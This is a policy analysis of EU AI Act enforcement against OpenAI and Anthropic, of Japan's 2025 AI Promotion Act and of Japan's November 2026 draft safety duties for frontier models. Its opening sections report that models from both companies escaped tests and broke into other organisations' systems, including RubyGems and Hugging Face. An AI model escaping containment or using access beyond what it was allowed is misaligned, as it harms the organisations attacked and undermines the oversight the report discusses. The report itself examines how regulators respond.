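On that date the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

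The AI Office intends to use these powers sparingly. It calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and plans to turn to formal powers when discussions are not enough. This makes sense for a small regulator that depends on companies for most of its knowledge, but companies could use the discussions to delay if the AI Office is slow to turn to its formal powers.

Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but the office needs more money, expertise and political support. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company facing a recall can say it has shut the model down and is now using another. He thought regulators should spell out the measures they could demand, such as cutting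 a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Such measures would be more useful than a recall after an accident in testing, when there may be no product to recall.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic when its new powers began. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported the talks on 1 August, after models from both companies had escaped tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Within weeks, the Commission used its powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

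In October, the AI Office began a more pointed inquiry. It found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any instance affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

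In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. So as of 6 December, the Commission had accused neither company of breaking the law in these break-ins.

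According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier incident, in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The EU's incident rule was therefore broad enough to cover this kind of event, but OpenAI did not comply even though it had signed the Code.

Timing may limit what the Commission can do about it. The duties applied in May, but the Commission had no power to fine developers until August. Under the guidelines, it will fine developers who are not fully compliant on or after 2 August 2026. The guidelines do not specify whether it can punish a breach that ended before then. A missing report is arguably a continuing breach, but a badly contained test in early summer is harder to describe that way.

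### Does the research exemption cover testing?

Both companies may have a defence in the Act itself. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, explains that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, and that the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act did not cover the break-ins because they happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market, and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

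The Commission has told Soares that risk duties apply from the start of a model's pre-training until its retirement. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Act's text gives the Commission a good deal of support. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and Article 52 requires notice of a model that has not yet crossed the threshold. Both provisions would be nearly pointless if everything before release were exempt. One recital exempts models that companies use purely internally, but recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, guide interpretation and cannot override the articles. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also notes that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk.

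The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception probably doesn't apply here, even though the model attacked a real company. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and these tests were supposed to stay in the laboratory.

The Commission's definition of a model may matter more, because it treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as a single model. On this reading, if a company has released one version and is testing an improved one, the model is already on the market and the exemption no longer applies. Only a model from a new pre-training run, with no version yet released, could benefit. This would shrink the exemption considerably, though a court might not accept it, because the guidelines don't bind courts.

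The Commission's position is weakest on models that never go on sale. The Act places its duties on "providers", meaning companies that put a model on the EU market. The guidelines stretch this to cover internal use that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. That might include a model that writes the code for a company's chatbot, but it might not include one that only does AI research, even though such a model could be the company's most capable and least understood. California's rule on internal use requires less, only confidential summaries, but it plainly applies to these research models.

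On balance, the Commission's reading is better for models on their way to market, because the alternative would defeat the purpose of duties that the legislature wrote with development in mind. But the exemption's wording is plain enough that a company could reasonably contest that reading, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. A Commission spokesperson was therefore too confident in saying in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. An amendment stating that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk would remove the doubt, whereas a court case could take years.

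### Cost, delay and changed practice

Companies have complained about the cost of the rules, but there is little measured evidence of it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. Meta said that the Code would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. These companies had an interest in lighter rules and were predicting the effects before the duties applied. Mistral still signed the Code, which suggests that it thought the burden was bearable, or at least better than not signing.

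The burden is likely to be heavier for small developers. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the chip time for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. A handful of safety specialists and lawyers would be a significant expense for a start-up that had spent that much on a model, but negligible for a company that spends billions a year on computing. The rebuttal procedure should help a small developer whose model is behind the frontier, though preparing the argument also costs money.

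Google launched its Bard chatbot late in the EU in 2023, and in 2024 Apple held back AI features there and Meta withheld a model that could process images. All three cases came before the AI Act's model rules applied, though people often cite such cases against the Act. The disputes behind them were mainly about data protection and, in Apple's case, competition law. The cases show that regulation can delay AI products in Europe, but they are not evidence of the effect of Article 55. A fair test would compare release dates inside and outside the EU for models above the threshold since August 2025, and separate out the effect of privacy law.

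Showing that the rules have made companies safer is just as hard. The Commission says it has held technical discussions with developers to improve how they assess and reduce risk, but it gives no measure of the result. Many of the largest developers had already promised to write safety frameworks in May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul more than a year before the Code, so the fact that a developer has a framework today is poor evidence that the EU caused it.

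The incidents of 2026 count against the rules so far, since they happened while the duties applied and involved companies that had signed the Code. They are weaker evidence of how the rules work when they can be enforced. There is one small sign of an effect on reporting. OpenAI did not report the incident in May, but it did notify the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. The Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers by then, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to report the break-in, which was far more serious and became public.

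## Japan's 2025 law: promotion without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) on 28 May 2025, about two months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The Act has no fines, licences or compute threshold. Most of its 28 articles direct the government to help people in Japan develop and use more AI. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* gives the aim as becoming "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". Part of the Act took effect on 4 June 2025 and the rest on 1 September.

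### What the Act contains

The Act's purpose, under Article 1, is to improve people's lives and develop the economy by promoting AI. Article 2 defines AI as technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement. This definition is broad enough to cover a factory's inspection camera as well as a frontier model, and the Act has no separate rules for frontier models.

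Under the basic principles in Article 3 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (Japanese Law Translation, official English version, 2025), Japan aims to keep the ability to develop AI at home, make its AI industry more competitive and take a leading role in international cooperation. The article also calls for transparency and other necessary measures because misused AI could facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It does not mention weapons or loss of control.

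Article 7, which matters most to companies, covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or uses AI in business. They should endeavour to use AI actively to work more efficiently and create new industries, and they must cooperate with national and local government measures. *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, describes the duty to cooperate as a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate". But the official translation has "must cooperate", and *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a One Asia Lawyers newsletter on Japanese AI law, stresses that this is stronger than the duty to use AI. Neither duty carries a penalty. The weaker "endeavour to cooperate" applies to research institutes and to citizens, who should also endeavour to deepen their understanding of AI.

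The Act has no clause on foreign companies. According to One Asia Lawyers, the minister responsible told the Diet in April 2025 that the law would apply to those doing business with people in Japan.

Article 18 requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan. Articles 19 to 28 establish the AI Strategic Headquarters, which drafts the plan. The Prime Minister chairs the headquarters, and every other minister is a member. It coordinates the ministries and has no power to license or punish companies. The Cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025 and the second in July 2026. Both plans aim to get people to use AI, strengthen Japan's ability to develop it, make it trustworthy, and adapt work and society to it.

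The government promotes AI mostly through these plans. Under the second, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), it is rolling out generative AI to 180,000 of its own employees, subsidising small firms that adopt AI, and developing a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer. The government is concentrating on AI for particular industries and on robots, where it hopes that data from Japan's factories and other workplaces will give the country an advantage.

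### What the government could do about a dangerous model

Suppose a foreign company offers a model in Japan, and researchers find that the model will plan attacks on power stations for anyone who asks. The government would start with Article 16, which directs it to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. Under Article 25, the headquarters could ask the company to cooperate, for example by providing documents or an explanation. The company would have a duty to cooperate, but the Act gives officials no way to force it to.

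Officials would then have to respond to what they found. Article 16 directs the state to give guidance, advice and information based on its research, and One Asia Lawyers note that the Japanese wording goes further than allowing this. The government could advise the company to strengthen the model's safeguards, or to withdraw the model until it had done so. It could also warn power companies and the public.

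The strongest measure would be to name the company. According to Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan*, Article 16 allows this when the government considers it necessary. Article 16 does not mention naming, so the power presumably comes from its general wording about providing information and taking other necessary measures. Committees in both houses of the Diet asked the government to protect trade secrets and not to demand excessive disclosure, which may make officials more cautious.

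The government's power under the Act stops there. Officials cannot fine the company, inspect its systems or order it to withdraw the model. The company also has no duty to tell them that it is training a frontier model, what its safety tests found, or that someone has stolen the weights. If the company told them nothing, officials might first learn of the danger from a newspaper or a foreign regulator. They could study a model that had not yet hurt anyone, but the developer could release it during the study.

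### What older laws add

Much of the binding law that applies to AI in Japan is in older statutes. The Cabinet Office's *中間とりまとめ* (February 2025), an interim report by a government study group, lists them. The table gives some of its examples.

| What goes wrong | Laws the study group listed |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car malfunctions and endangers people | Road vehicle, product liability and accident compensation laws |
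| Someone uses generative AI to write a computer virus | Criminal Code and the law on unauthorised access |
| An employer uses AI to make unsuitable hiring or dismissal decisions | Labour, anti-discrimination and data protection laws |
| A chatbot misleads a user with false information | Civil Code |
| People lose control of an artificial general intelligence | None |

Some of these laws are strict. The health minister must approve the riskiest medical devices, whether or not they use AI, before a company can sell them, and a self-driving car needs official approval before it goes on the road. The Criminal Code applies whatever tool an offender uses. Criminal cases in Japan have already involved a virus made with generative AI and a fraud that used AI-generated women.

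But these laws mostly regulate finished products and punish people who misuse them. They do not require the developer of a general-purpose model to look for dangerous abilities before release. The study group also noted that no law dealt with losing control of an artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. The Diet passed the Act less than four months later without filling that gap. The study group left further measures on AI-assisted weapons development and cyberattacks to the ministries concerned.

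### Guidelines and the Hiroshima AI Process

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), adopted on 19 December 2025, names ten things that everyone involved with AI should consider, including safety, fairness, transparency and security. According to One Asia Lawyers, businesses in particular should:

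- manage AI risks throughout a system's life, with senior managers involved;
- explain where training data came from, as far as is reasonable, and tell users about the system's limits;
- assess how criminals could misuse the system, take precautions, and work on ways to mark AI-generated content;
- plan how to limit the damage and recover quickly from a failure;
- consult the owners of the data they use.

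None of this is binding. The headquarters deliberately set no absolute standard and left each organisation to decide what suits its role and technology. A developer could therefore follow the guidelines in good faith without setting a level of risk at which it would hold a model back. Two ministries also publish a more practical handbook for businesses, which they updated in March 2026 to cover AI agents.

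The international norms in Article 13 come largely from a process that Japan started. At the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched talks on rules for generative AI. In December, the G7's leaders approved a set of principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The principles include identifying and dealing with risks during development, before release and after release. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined a wider group of supporters.

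The reporting system began in February 2025. Organisations that develop advanced AI describe how they follow the code of conduct, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes their answers on its website. Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese, were in the first batch in April 2025. By December the total was 24.

This works somewhat like California's SB 53, but without enforcement by an Attorney General. Customers and researchers can read the reports and compare companies, and a company that publishes a careless answer may embarrass itself. But any company can decline to report, and Japan's Act does not require those that do report to do what they say in their reports. The Diet's committees wanted the government to accept these reports as meeting any domestic reporting duties it created, so that companies would not have to do the work twice. That would give the reports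 some legal weight, but only if Japan created such duties.

### From binding rules to voluntary ones

A year before the Act passed, the government was considering stricter rules. In its May 2024 paper *「AI制度に関する考え方」について*, the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team noted criticism that self-regulation might not reduce risk enough. It also observed that the EU and the United States were placing legal duties on developers of large models, whereas Japan had none. The team asked whether Japan needed a law requiring developers of high-impact, high-risk models to set up risk management and disclose information.

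The team favoured "co-regulation" if the government did legislate. A statute would set the basic duties, and government and industry experts would work out the details at a body such as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Japan had set up that February. Start-ups and other low-risk developers would remain under voluntary guidelines. This is quite close to the EU's combination of a statute and a code of practice.

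The paper did not commit the government to a law. It reported arguments that rules would reassure people and so encourage them to use AI, but would also cost companies money, might make them hesitate, and would be hard to enforce online against developers who ignored the rules. The team also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator that cannot understand a technology comes to depend on the companies it oversees.

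The study group took up the question in August 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, companies and public bodies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary. In its interim report, the group took a narrower view of regulation, arguing that the government should generally respect companies' autonomy and regulate by law only where it could not expect voluntary efforts to deal with a problem. The group was also wary of thresholds based on computing power or user numbers, because some highly capable models were not especially large.

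The group still wanted a statute for some things. Officials could not investigate AI without information from companies, including foreign ones, so the group thought the law should let the government ask for their cooperation. These ideas became Articles 7 and 16. The Cabinet sent its bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025, just over three weeks after the report.

The 2024 paper had cited a US order that required developers of very large models to report to the government. President Trump revoked that order two weeks before the study group finished, which may have made the softer choice easier. But the group had already discussed a draft in December 2024, so the revocation cannot be the whole explanation.

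### The government's reasons

The government's first reason was that Japan was behind in AI use and investment. The study group cited a 2023 survey in which 9.1% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Japan also ranked twelfth for private AI investment in a 2024 Stanford report. Officials feared that strict rules would widen the gap.

The second reason given in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* was public unease. In an international survey by the accounting firm KPMG, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among the 17 countries surveyed. About 77% thought AI needed regulation. In another survey, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against the misuse of AI. These figures are better evidence for binding rules than for a law without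 penalties.

Unease probably does not explain much of Japan's low use of AI either. When a 2024 survey asked people why they did not use generative AI, 40.4% said they had no need for it and 38.6% said they did not know how to use it. Fewer than 4% mentioned leaks, security or safety. This suggests that training would increase use more than stricter or looser rules would.

The third reason was international compatibility. The study group argued that if Japan's rules were compatible with those of other countries, Japanese companies could export more easily and people in Japan could keep using foreign services. This is a good reason to follow the Hiroshima code but a weaker reason to keep it voluntary, because a Japanese developer that sells a model in Europe must meet the EU's binding duties anyway.

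### Does soft law suit frontier AI?

Flexibility is the best argument for the Japanese approach, as it is for California's. Ministries can revise guidelines at any time, whereas a law that imposed penalties could be changed only by the Diet. The study group also thought that Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that a new regulation might lead them to abandon research it did not cover.

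Another advantage is that companies may be more open about failures with officials who cannot fine them. FPF argues that the prospect of being named could strongly deter bad behavior in a business culture that prizes reputation.

These arguments are much weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. The study group acknowledged that foreign companies provide most of the generative AI used in Japan. A careful Japanese manufacturer may well follow guidelines that nobody enforces, but that is little evidence of how an American or Chinese laboratory will behave when racing its rivals. The fear of deterring small companies is also a poor argument against the 2024 proposal, which would have exempted them.

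A company's openness also depends on how serious the problem is. It may gladly tell the government about a minor fault, but it has much more to lose by reporting that it has lost control of a model. The government most needs the information in that situation, and the Act cannot make the company provide it.

Some early evidence also suggested that voluntary governance was not working well. In a 2023 PwC survey cited by the study group, more companies in Japan than in the United States worried about unreliable quality, opaque systems and fake content, but fewer were taking measures to govern AI risks. The survey predates the government's April 2024 handbook for businesses, so practice may have improved since.

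The government has one way to put pressure on developers that doesn't depend on their goodwill. As a large customer, it can refuse to buy a model whose developer won't answer its questions. The study group recommended guidelines for public purchasing partly to encourage suppliers to improve safety. But a developer that values the Japanese government's business probably cooperates already, and refusing to buy a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

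### Has promotion worked?

A promotion law should at least promote AI. The Cabinet Office's slides of July 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), give figures from two rounds of a government survey on generative AI:

| | Individuals, 2023 | Individuals, 2024 | Businesses, 2023 | Businesses, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 46.8% | 55.2% |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 84.7% | 90.6% |
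| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 72.7% | 90.3% |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 95.8% |

Individual use in Japan nearly tripled, but the gap with the United States grew from 37 to 42 percentage points. Among businesses, the gap with the United States narrowed slightly, while the gap with Germany grew from 26 to 35 points. The individual figures are not strictly comparable because, according to the slides, the first survey counted people who use generative AI and the second counted people who have ever used it. Both surveys predate the Act.

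Microsoft more recently estimated that 22.5% of Japan's population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. That ranked only 48th in the world, but Japan had the third-fastest growth since the first half of 2025. The Act came into force during this period, so it may have contributed, but the Cabinet Office links the growth to large improvements in how well models handle Japanese. Microsoft's estimates put China at only 16.4%, so they clearly measure something different from the government's survey.

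Japan is competing with large private investments in AI abroad. The Cabinet Office put the American total at $285.9 billion, about 24 times China's. For Japan, it cites a forecast that annual investment in data centres will triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion yen in 2029. The market research firm IDC Japan made that forecast in April 2025, before the Diet passed the Act, so the growth would not prove that the law worked.

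Public spending is harder to judge. Article 10 requires the government to take the necessary financial measures but doesn't specify an amount. In the second Basic Plan, the government projects investment of 23.1 trillion yen in AI for particular industries, 10.5 trillion yen in physical AI such as robots, and 68 trillion yen in semiconductors, all by fiscal year 2040. These figures are forecasts rather than budgets, and they combine public and private investment.

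In the same plan, the government admitted that the gaps between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment "had in fact widened by 2025". This is awkward for a country that aims to be the world's most AI-friendly, but it does not show that the Act failed. The Act took full effect only in September 2025, and the Cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December. Subsidies and training programmes could hardly have changed national figures that year. The gaps might also have been wider without the Act.

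Regulation was probably not the main reason for Japan's lag in AI. In *AIの現状と課題*, a set of slides that includes some personal views, Watanabe (2025) blames the country's slow development of AI on too little investment, a shortage of skilled people, limited training data, the Japanese language and a cautious culture, among other things. Watanabe argues that companies have been slow to use AI because they do not see the benefits, worry about malfunctions and employ few IT specialists. A law can help with some of these problems, but only over several years.

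The figures are evidence against the claim that light regulation is enough to make a country adopt AI. Japan had no binding rules for large models in 2023 or 2024, yet it was far behind Germany in AI adoption, even though the EU was bringing in a strict law there. The figures do not show that the EU's rules are harmless, because most of those rules did not yet apply.

The government also promised to make AI trustworthy, and the most concrete measure of this is the size of AISI. AISI publishes guides to testing AI systems and would supply much of the technical expertise the government needs to investigate a model. In the first Basic Plan, the government said it would drastically strengthen AISI, using Britain's institute as the benchmark. In the July 2026 slides, roughly doubling AISI's current staff is still a plan. More staff would help AISI spot a dangerous model, but it would still need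 the developer's cooperation to examine the model closely.

The Diet left room for stricter rules from the start. The Act requires the government to review how the law is working, and Diet committees asked ministers to consider regulation in proportion to risk if new dangers emerged that existing laws could not handle. By July 2026 the government was warning of AI agents that find and exploit software flaws on their own, and it promised to review the Act continuously.

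## Japan's 2026 proposal: safety duties for the most capable models

On 27 November 2026, a Japanese government panel outlined a bill that would add binding safety duties and penalties to the AI Promotion Act. Companies that offer the most capable AI services in Japan would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer officials' questions. Four months earlier, in the second AI Basic Plan, the government had promised only to keep the Act under review.

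### From a review to a draft bill

The review started as one item in a larger drive to spread AI. On 22 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara assigned tasks to several ministers at the first meeting of a new council on AI and digital reform. The main tasks on spreading AI were due by the end of the year. He also asked Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI strategy, to review the AI Act and strengthen the AI Safety Institute (AISI), but set no deadline, according to *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

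The review moved quickly anyway. The Cabinet Office gave it to a seven-member working group on the legal system (制度の在り方検討ワーキンググループ), made up of three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. The chair, Professor Shishido of the University of Tokyo, had already told the council that developers should be legally required to report to the government, so that it could react if self-improving AI began to destabilise society.

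The group first met on 28 October. Members doubted that Article 16 of the 2025 Act, which lets officials gather information and give guidance, was enough. One thought it might be time to require some disclosure by law, according to minutes reported in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Article 16 is written for cases where someone's rights have already been harmed, so a member asked whether officials could demand reports when harm was only likely. Another pointed out that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use and leave the development and testing of models unregulated.

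In a draft of 18 November, the working group noted that the government had made inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. It did not disclose which companies or how many had refused, or what officials had asked, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). These omissions matter because the draft argues for stronger powers. The claim is still easy to believe, because a company that ignores an inquiry under the 2025 Act faces no penalty.

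On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international meeting on AI security, hosted by the French government, that Japan would go ahead with reviewing the AI Act and related rules, according to Furukawa. He told reporters the next day that Japan would also use AISI's expertise to assess risks and share information with other countries, and that it hoped to host an AI summit soon. These remarks committed Japan to a review and to cooperation, but not to binding duties.

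One day later, the working group saw a proposal for binding duties. Officials saw a strong need for new law only where an AI system was above a certain level of capability and the risk was one of a few specified kinds. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else.

The draft of 18 November, which members reviewed by circulating papers, provided much of the detail. The outline followed nine days later. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the outline would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. The technology site IT Home, citing the Kyodo news agency, added that companies would have to report serious incidents and that the government was also concerned about loss of control.

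### The proposed duties

The working group's draft lists five things to write into law. The table sets them beside the current Act.

| | 2025 Act | Draft of 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Voluntary guidelines | A legal duty for the providers covered |
| Serious harm | No duty to report it | A duty to report it |
| Questions from officials | A duty to cooperate, without a penalty | A duty to answer, with a penalty for refusing |
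| What officials can do next | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then binding orders |
| AISI | Publishes guides and evaluates models | A larger role, not yet defined |

The duty to take safety measures is the biggest change in principle, but the draft sets no standard for it. A careful provider would presumably test its model for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and block harmful requests. But it might not learn whether officials considered this enough until they sent a recommendation. The working group wanted any duties to be clear and predictable, so more detailed rules will probably follow.

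The reporting rules go further than Article 16 because officials could demand information when serious harm had occurred or might occur. However, the company's duty to report without being asked seems to cover only harm that has occurred. As under California's SB 53, the company might therefore not have to report a theft of its model's weights, and officials could ask about the theft only if they heard of it some other way.

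None of the five items would require a company to publish anything. California relies on journalists and watchdog groups to compare a developer's promises with its conduct, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. In Japan, officials would have to do almost all of that work, and they would need enough technical knowledge to tell a good answer from an evasive one.

AISI is the obvious source of that knowledge. A discussion paper for the October council noted that government bodies in other major countries continuously assess what advanced AI can do, and raised the question of whether Japan should set up its own system. Neither the paper nor the draft settles how AISI would get access to a model if the developer refused. A right to test models would be much more useful than only being able to request information about them.

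### What "indirect" penalties punish

The working group proposed what it called indirect penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate with the government. It rejected direct penalties for what a company does or fails to do in developing or using AI.

If a foreign company offered a model that would plan attacks on power stations for anyone who asked, the company would probably be breaking its duty under the draft to take safety measures, but the government could not fine it for that. Officials would first ask for a report on the model's safeguards, and the company would risk a penalty if it did not answer. If it answered, officials could recommend stronger safeguards. If it ignored the recommendation, they could issue an order, and the company would risk a penalty if it disobeyed. A company that cooperated at every step would face no penalty under the Act, even if someone had already used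 the model to attack a power station, though it could still face a lawsuit or prosecution under other laws.

The draft is inconsistent about when companies risk a penalty. Its list of provisions ties penalties to breaches of reporting duties and orders, but its explanation ties them to not following a recommendation or a request for a report, which would make recommendations binding in effect. The list looks more reliable, because the proposal of 11 November also attached the penalty to orders.

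The design is sensible because the instruction to "take measures to ensure safety" is vague, and a company could honestly misjudge what it requires. With an order, the company knows exactly what it must do before it can be punished for not doing it. The threat of punishment is also aimed at refusals to answer, which have already caused trouble.

But the process is slower than the incidents it is meant to address, since AI agents can break into another company's systems long before an official has drafted a letter. It also weakens companies' incentive to prepare, because they could put off expensive safeguards until officials asked for them. Without first issuing an order, the EU can fine developers for failing to reduce risk, and California can fine them for breaking their own safety frameworks.

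Indirect penalties therefore suit disputes about whether safeguards were good enough. They are a poor response to a company that released a dangerous model with no safeguards, because any company should know this is wrong without a letter from an official. Someone at the working group's first meeting had raised direct penalties and emergency orders for cases that threaten public safety, but the draft did not take up direct penalties.

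### Who would be covered

The draft limits the new duties by risk, capability and use in Japan. It covers risks that have become more prominent since the Diet passed the Act in 2025: misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. The working group considered it inappropriate to regulate all AI risks through one law.

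A model would be covered if it could play a central role in causing such harm. The group would consider exempting services that are low-risk by design, such as those for one specialised purpose. It set no numerical threshold. Its papers compare the EU and California compute thresholds, but a member said that the necessary compute would fall over time and that capability tests would also be needed. One member warned that firms unable to tell whether they were covered would become overcautious.

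The working group thought the rules should cover any AI service used "to a certain extent" in Japan, wherever the provider is based. The amount of use required is still undecided. A threshold based on the number of users would exclude a capable model with only a few dozen customers in Japan, even if one of them ran a power grid.

Including foreign companies in a statute is easier than making them obey it. At the first meeting, members worried that Japanese companies would carry most of the burden if Japan could not enforce the rules abroad. A company that only puts a model online for download has very little to lose by defying an order, unlike one with an office and large customers in Tokyo. IT Home's account of a Kyodo report from 11 November also raised the problem of how to protect Japanese users' interests if the rules applied to American developers.

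Many Japanese businesses build products on other companies' models. For example, a bank might use an American model in its customer service chatbot. The working group thought the model's provider should take the safety measures, and was wary of putting the same duties on a firm that only uses a model whose safety the law already ensures. This division is sensible because the bank cannot inspect the model's training or change its weights. It is less clear who is responsible when the bank gives the model tools that the developer never tested, such as access to payment systems.

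A larger gap is that the draft applies to companies that provide AI as a service, and a laboratory that trained a powerful model only for its own research would not be providing one. The final bill might also cover development. Kyodo described the duties as covering companies that develop and operate high-performance AI, and in early November officials still planned to discuss how to treat research, development and provision separately. The current draft, however, contains no clear pre-training safety duty. Members recognised that open-weight models are also difficult to regulate, because officials may not know who developed them and users can run them without a provider.

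### What the companies asked for

On 11 November, the working group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three American ones (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). The Cabinet Office withheld the papers that Sakana AI and OpenAI submitted, so the public cannot compare what OpenAI wanted with what the proposal contains.

Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported clear rules for frontier developers under government oversight. Its examples of binding measures included reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It wanted countries to accept each other's evaluations and reports, so that a company would have to produce each only once. It also wanted a company's voluntary reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards its legal duties.

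Google advised Japan to avoid "rigid" regulation and any duties that applied before a company offered its AI to users. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to cover only incidents that caused serious damage in Japan, and to fit with existing cyberattack reports. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it published its model weights. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, asked the government to request only necessary information, protect trade secrets and apply the rules equally to services run from abroad.

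| Request | Made by | Draft of 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules and government oversight for frontier AI | Anthropic | Included |
| A risk report every six months | Anthropic | Not on the list of provisions |
| One evaluation and one report accepted across countries | Anthropic | Promises to align with foreign rules, without mutual acceptance |
| No duties before a service is offered | Google | Largely met, since the duties fall on service providers |
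| Incident reports only after serious damage in Japan | Google | Partly met, but officials could also ask about likely harm |
| Protection for trade secrets | SB Intuitions | Accepted as a principle |
| Equal treatment of foreign providers | Google and SB Intuitions | Included, if the service has enough users in Japan |

The draft appeared a week after the hearing and resembles the companies' requests in many places, but this is weak evidence that the companies shaped it. Members of the working group had already raised enforcement abroad and the need to leave some problems to other laws. Companies and regulators can also have good reasons to agree, as they do about duplicate paperwork.

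Google's request about timing deserves more scepticism. Duties that start when a company offers its AI to users spare it from disclosing unfinished work, but they would not cover thefts during training or accidents in internal testing. The government could address the commercial concern by keeping early reports confidential, and it would still be warned of these incidents.

Anthropic's six-monthly report would have filled part of this gap, because officials would have learned about new dangers at fixed intervals. Leaving it out saves companies some work but makes the scheme depend more on officials asking the right question in time.

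### What stays promotional

The bill would amend a promotion law without changing its main purpose. According to the draft, regulating the development or use of AI as such is "not appropriate", and the policy of supporting research and competitiveness does not need to change. Voluntary guidance will remain the answer to most risks. Since August, a separate expert group has been revising the list of risks in the government's handbook for businesses, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026).

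Meanwhile, the government is trying to remove legal barriers to AI. The council that Kihara chairs with Furukawa is preparing "AI and digital reform principles" to guide this work. Under these principles, ministries would look for rules that unreasonably require a human action or a paper document. They would generally permit safe trials that collect data for AI development, and use the results to update the rules. From 19 to 30 October, the government asked companies and the public which rules hindered them.

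Some of the changes are well advanced. In August, the police agency revised the conditions for testing walking robots on public roads, and the justice ministry explained how AI legal services fit with the law that reserves legal work for lawyers. The health ministry is considering whether one doctor, instead of at least two, could read scans from public screening programmes if accuracy did not suffer.

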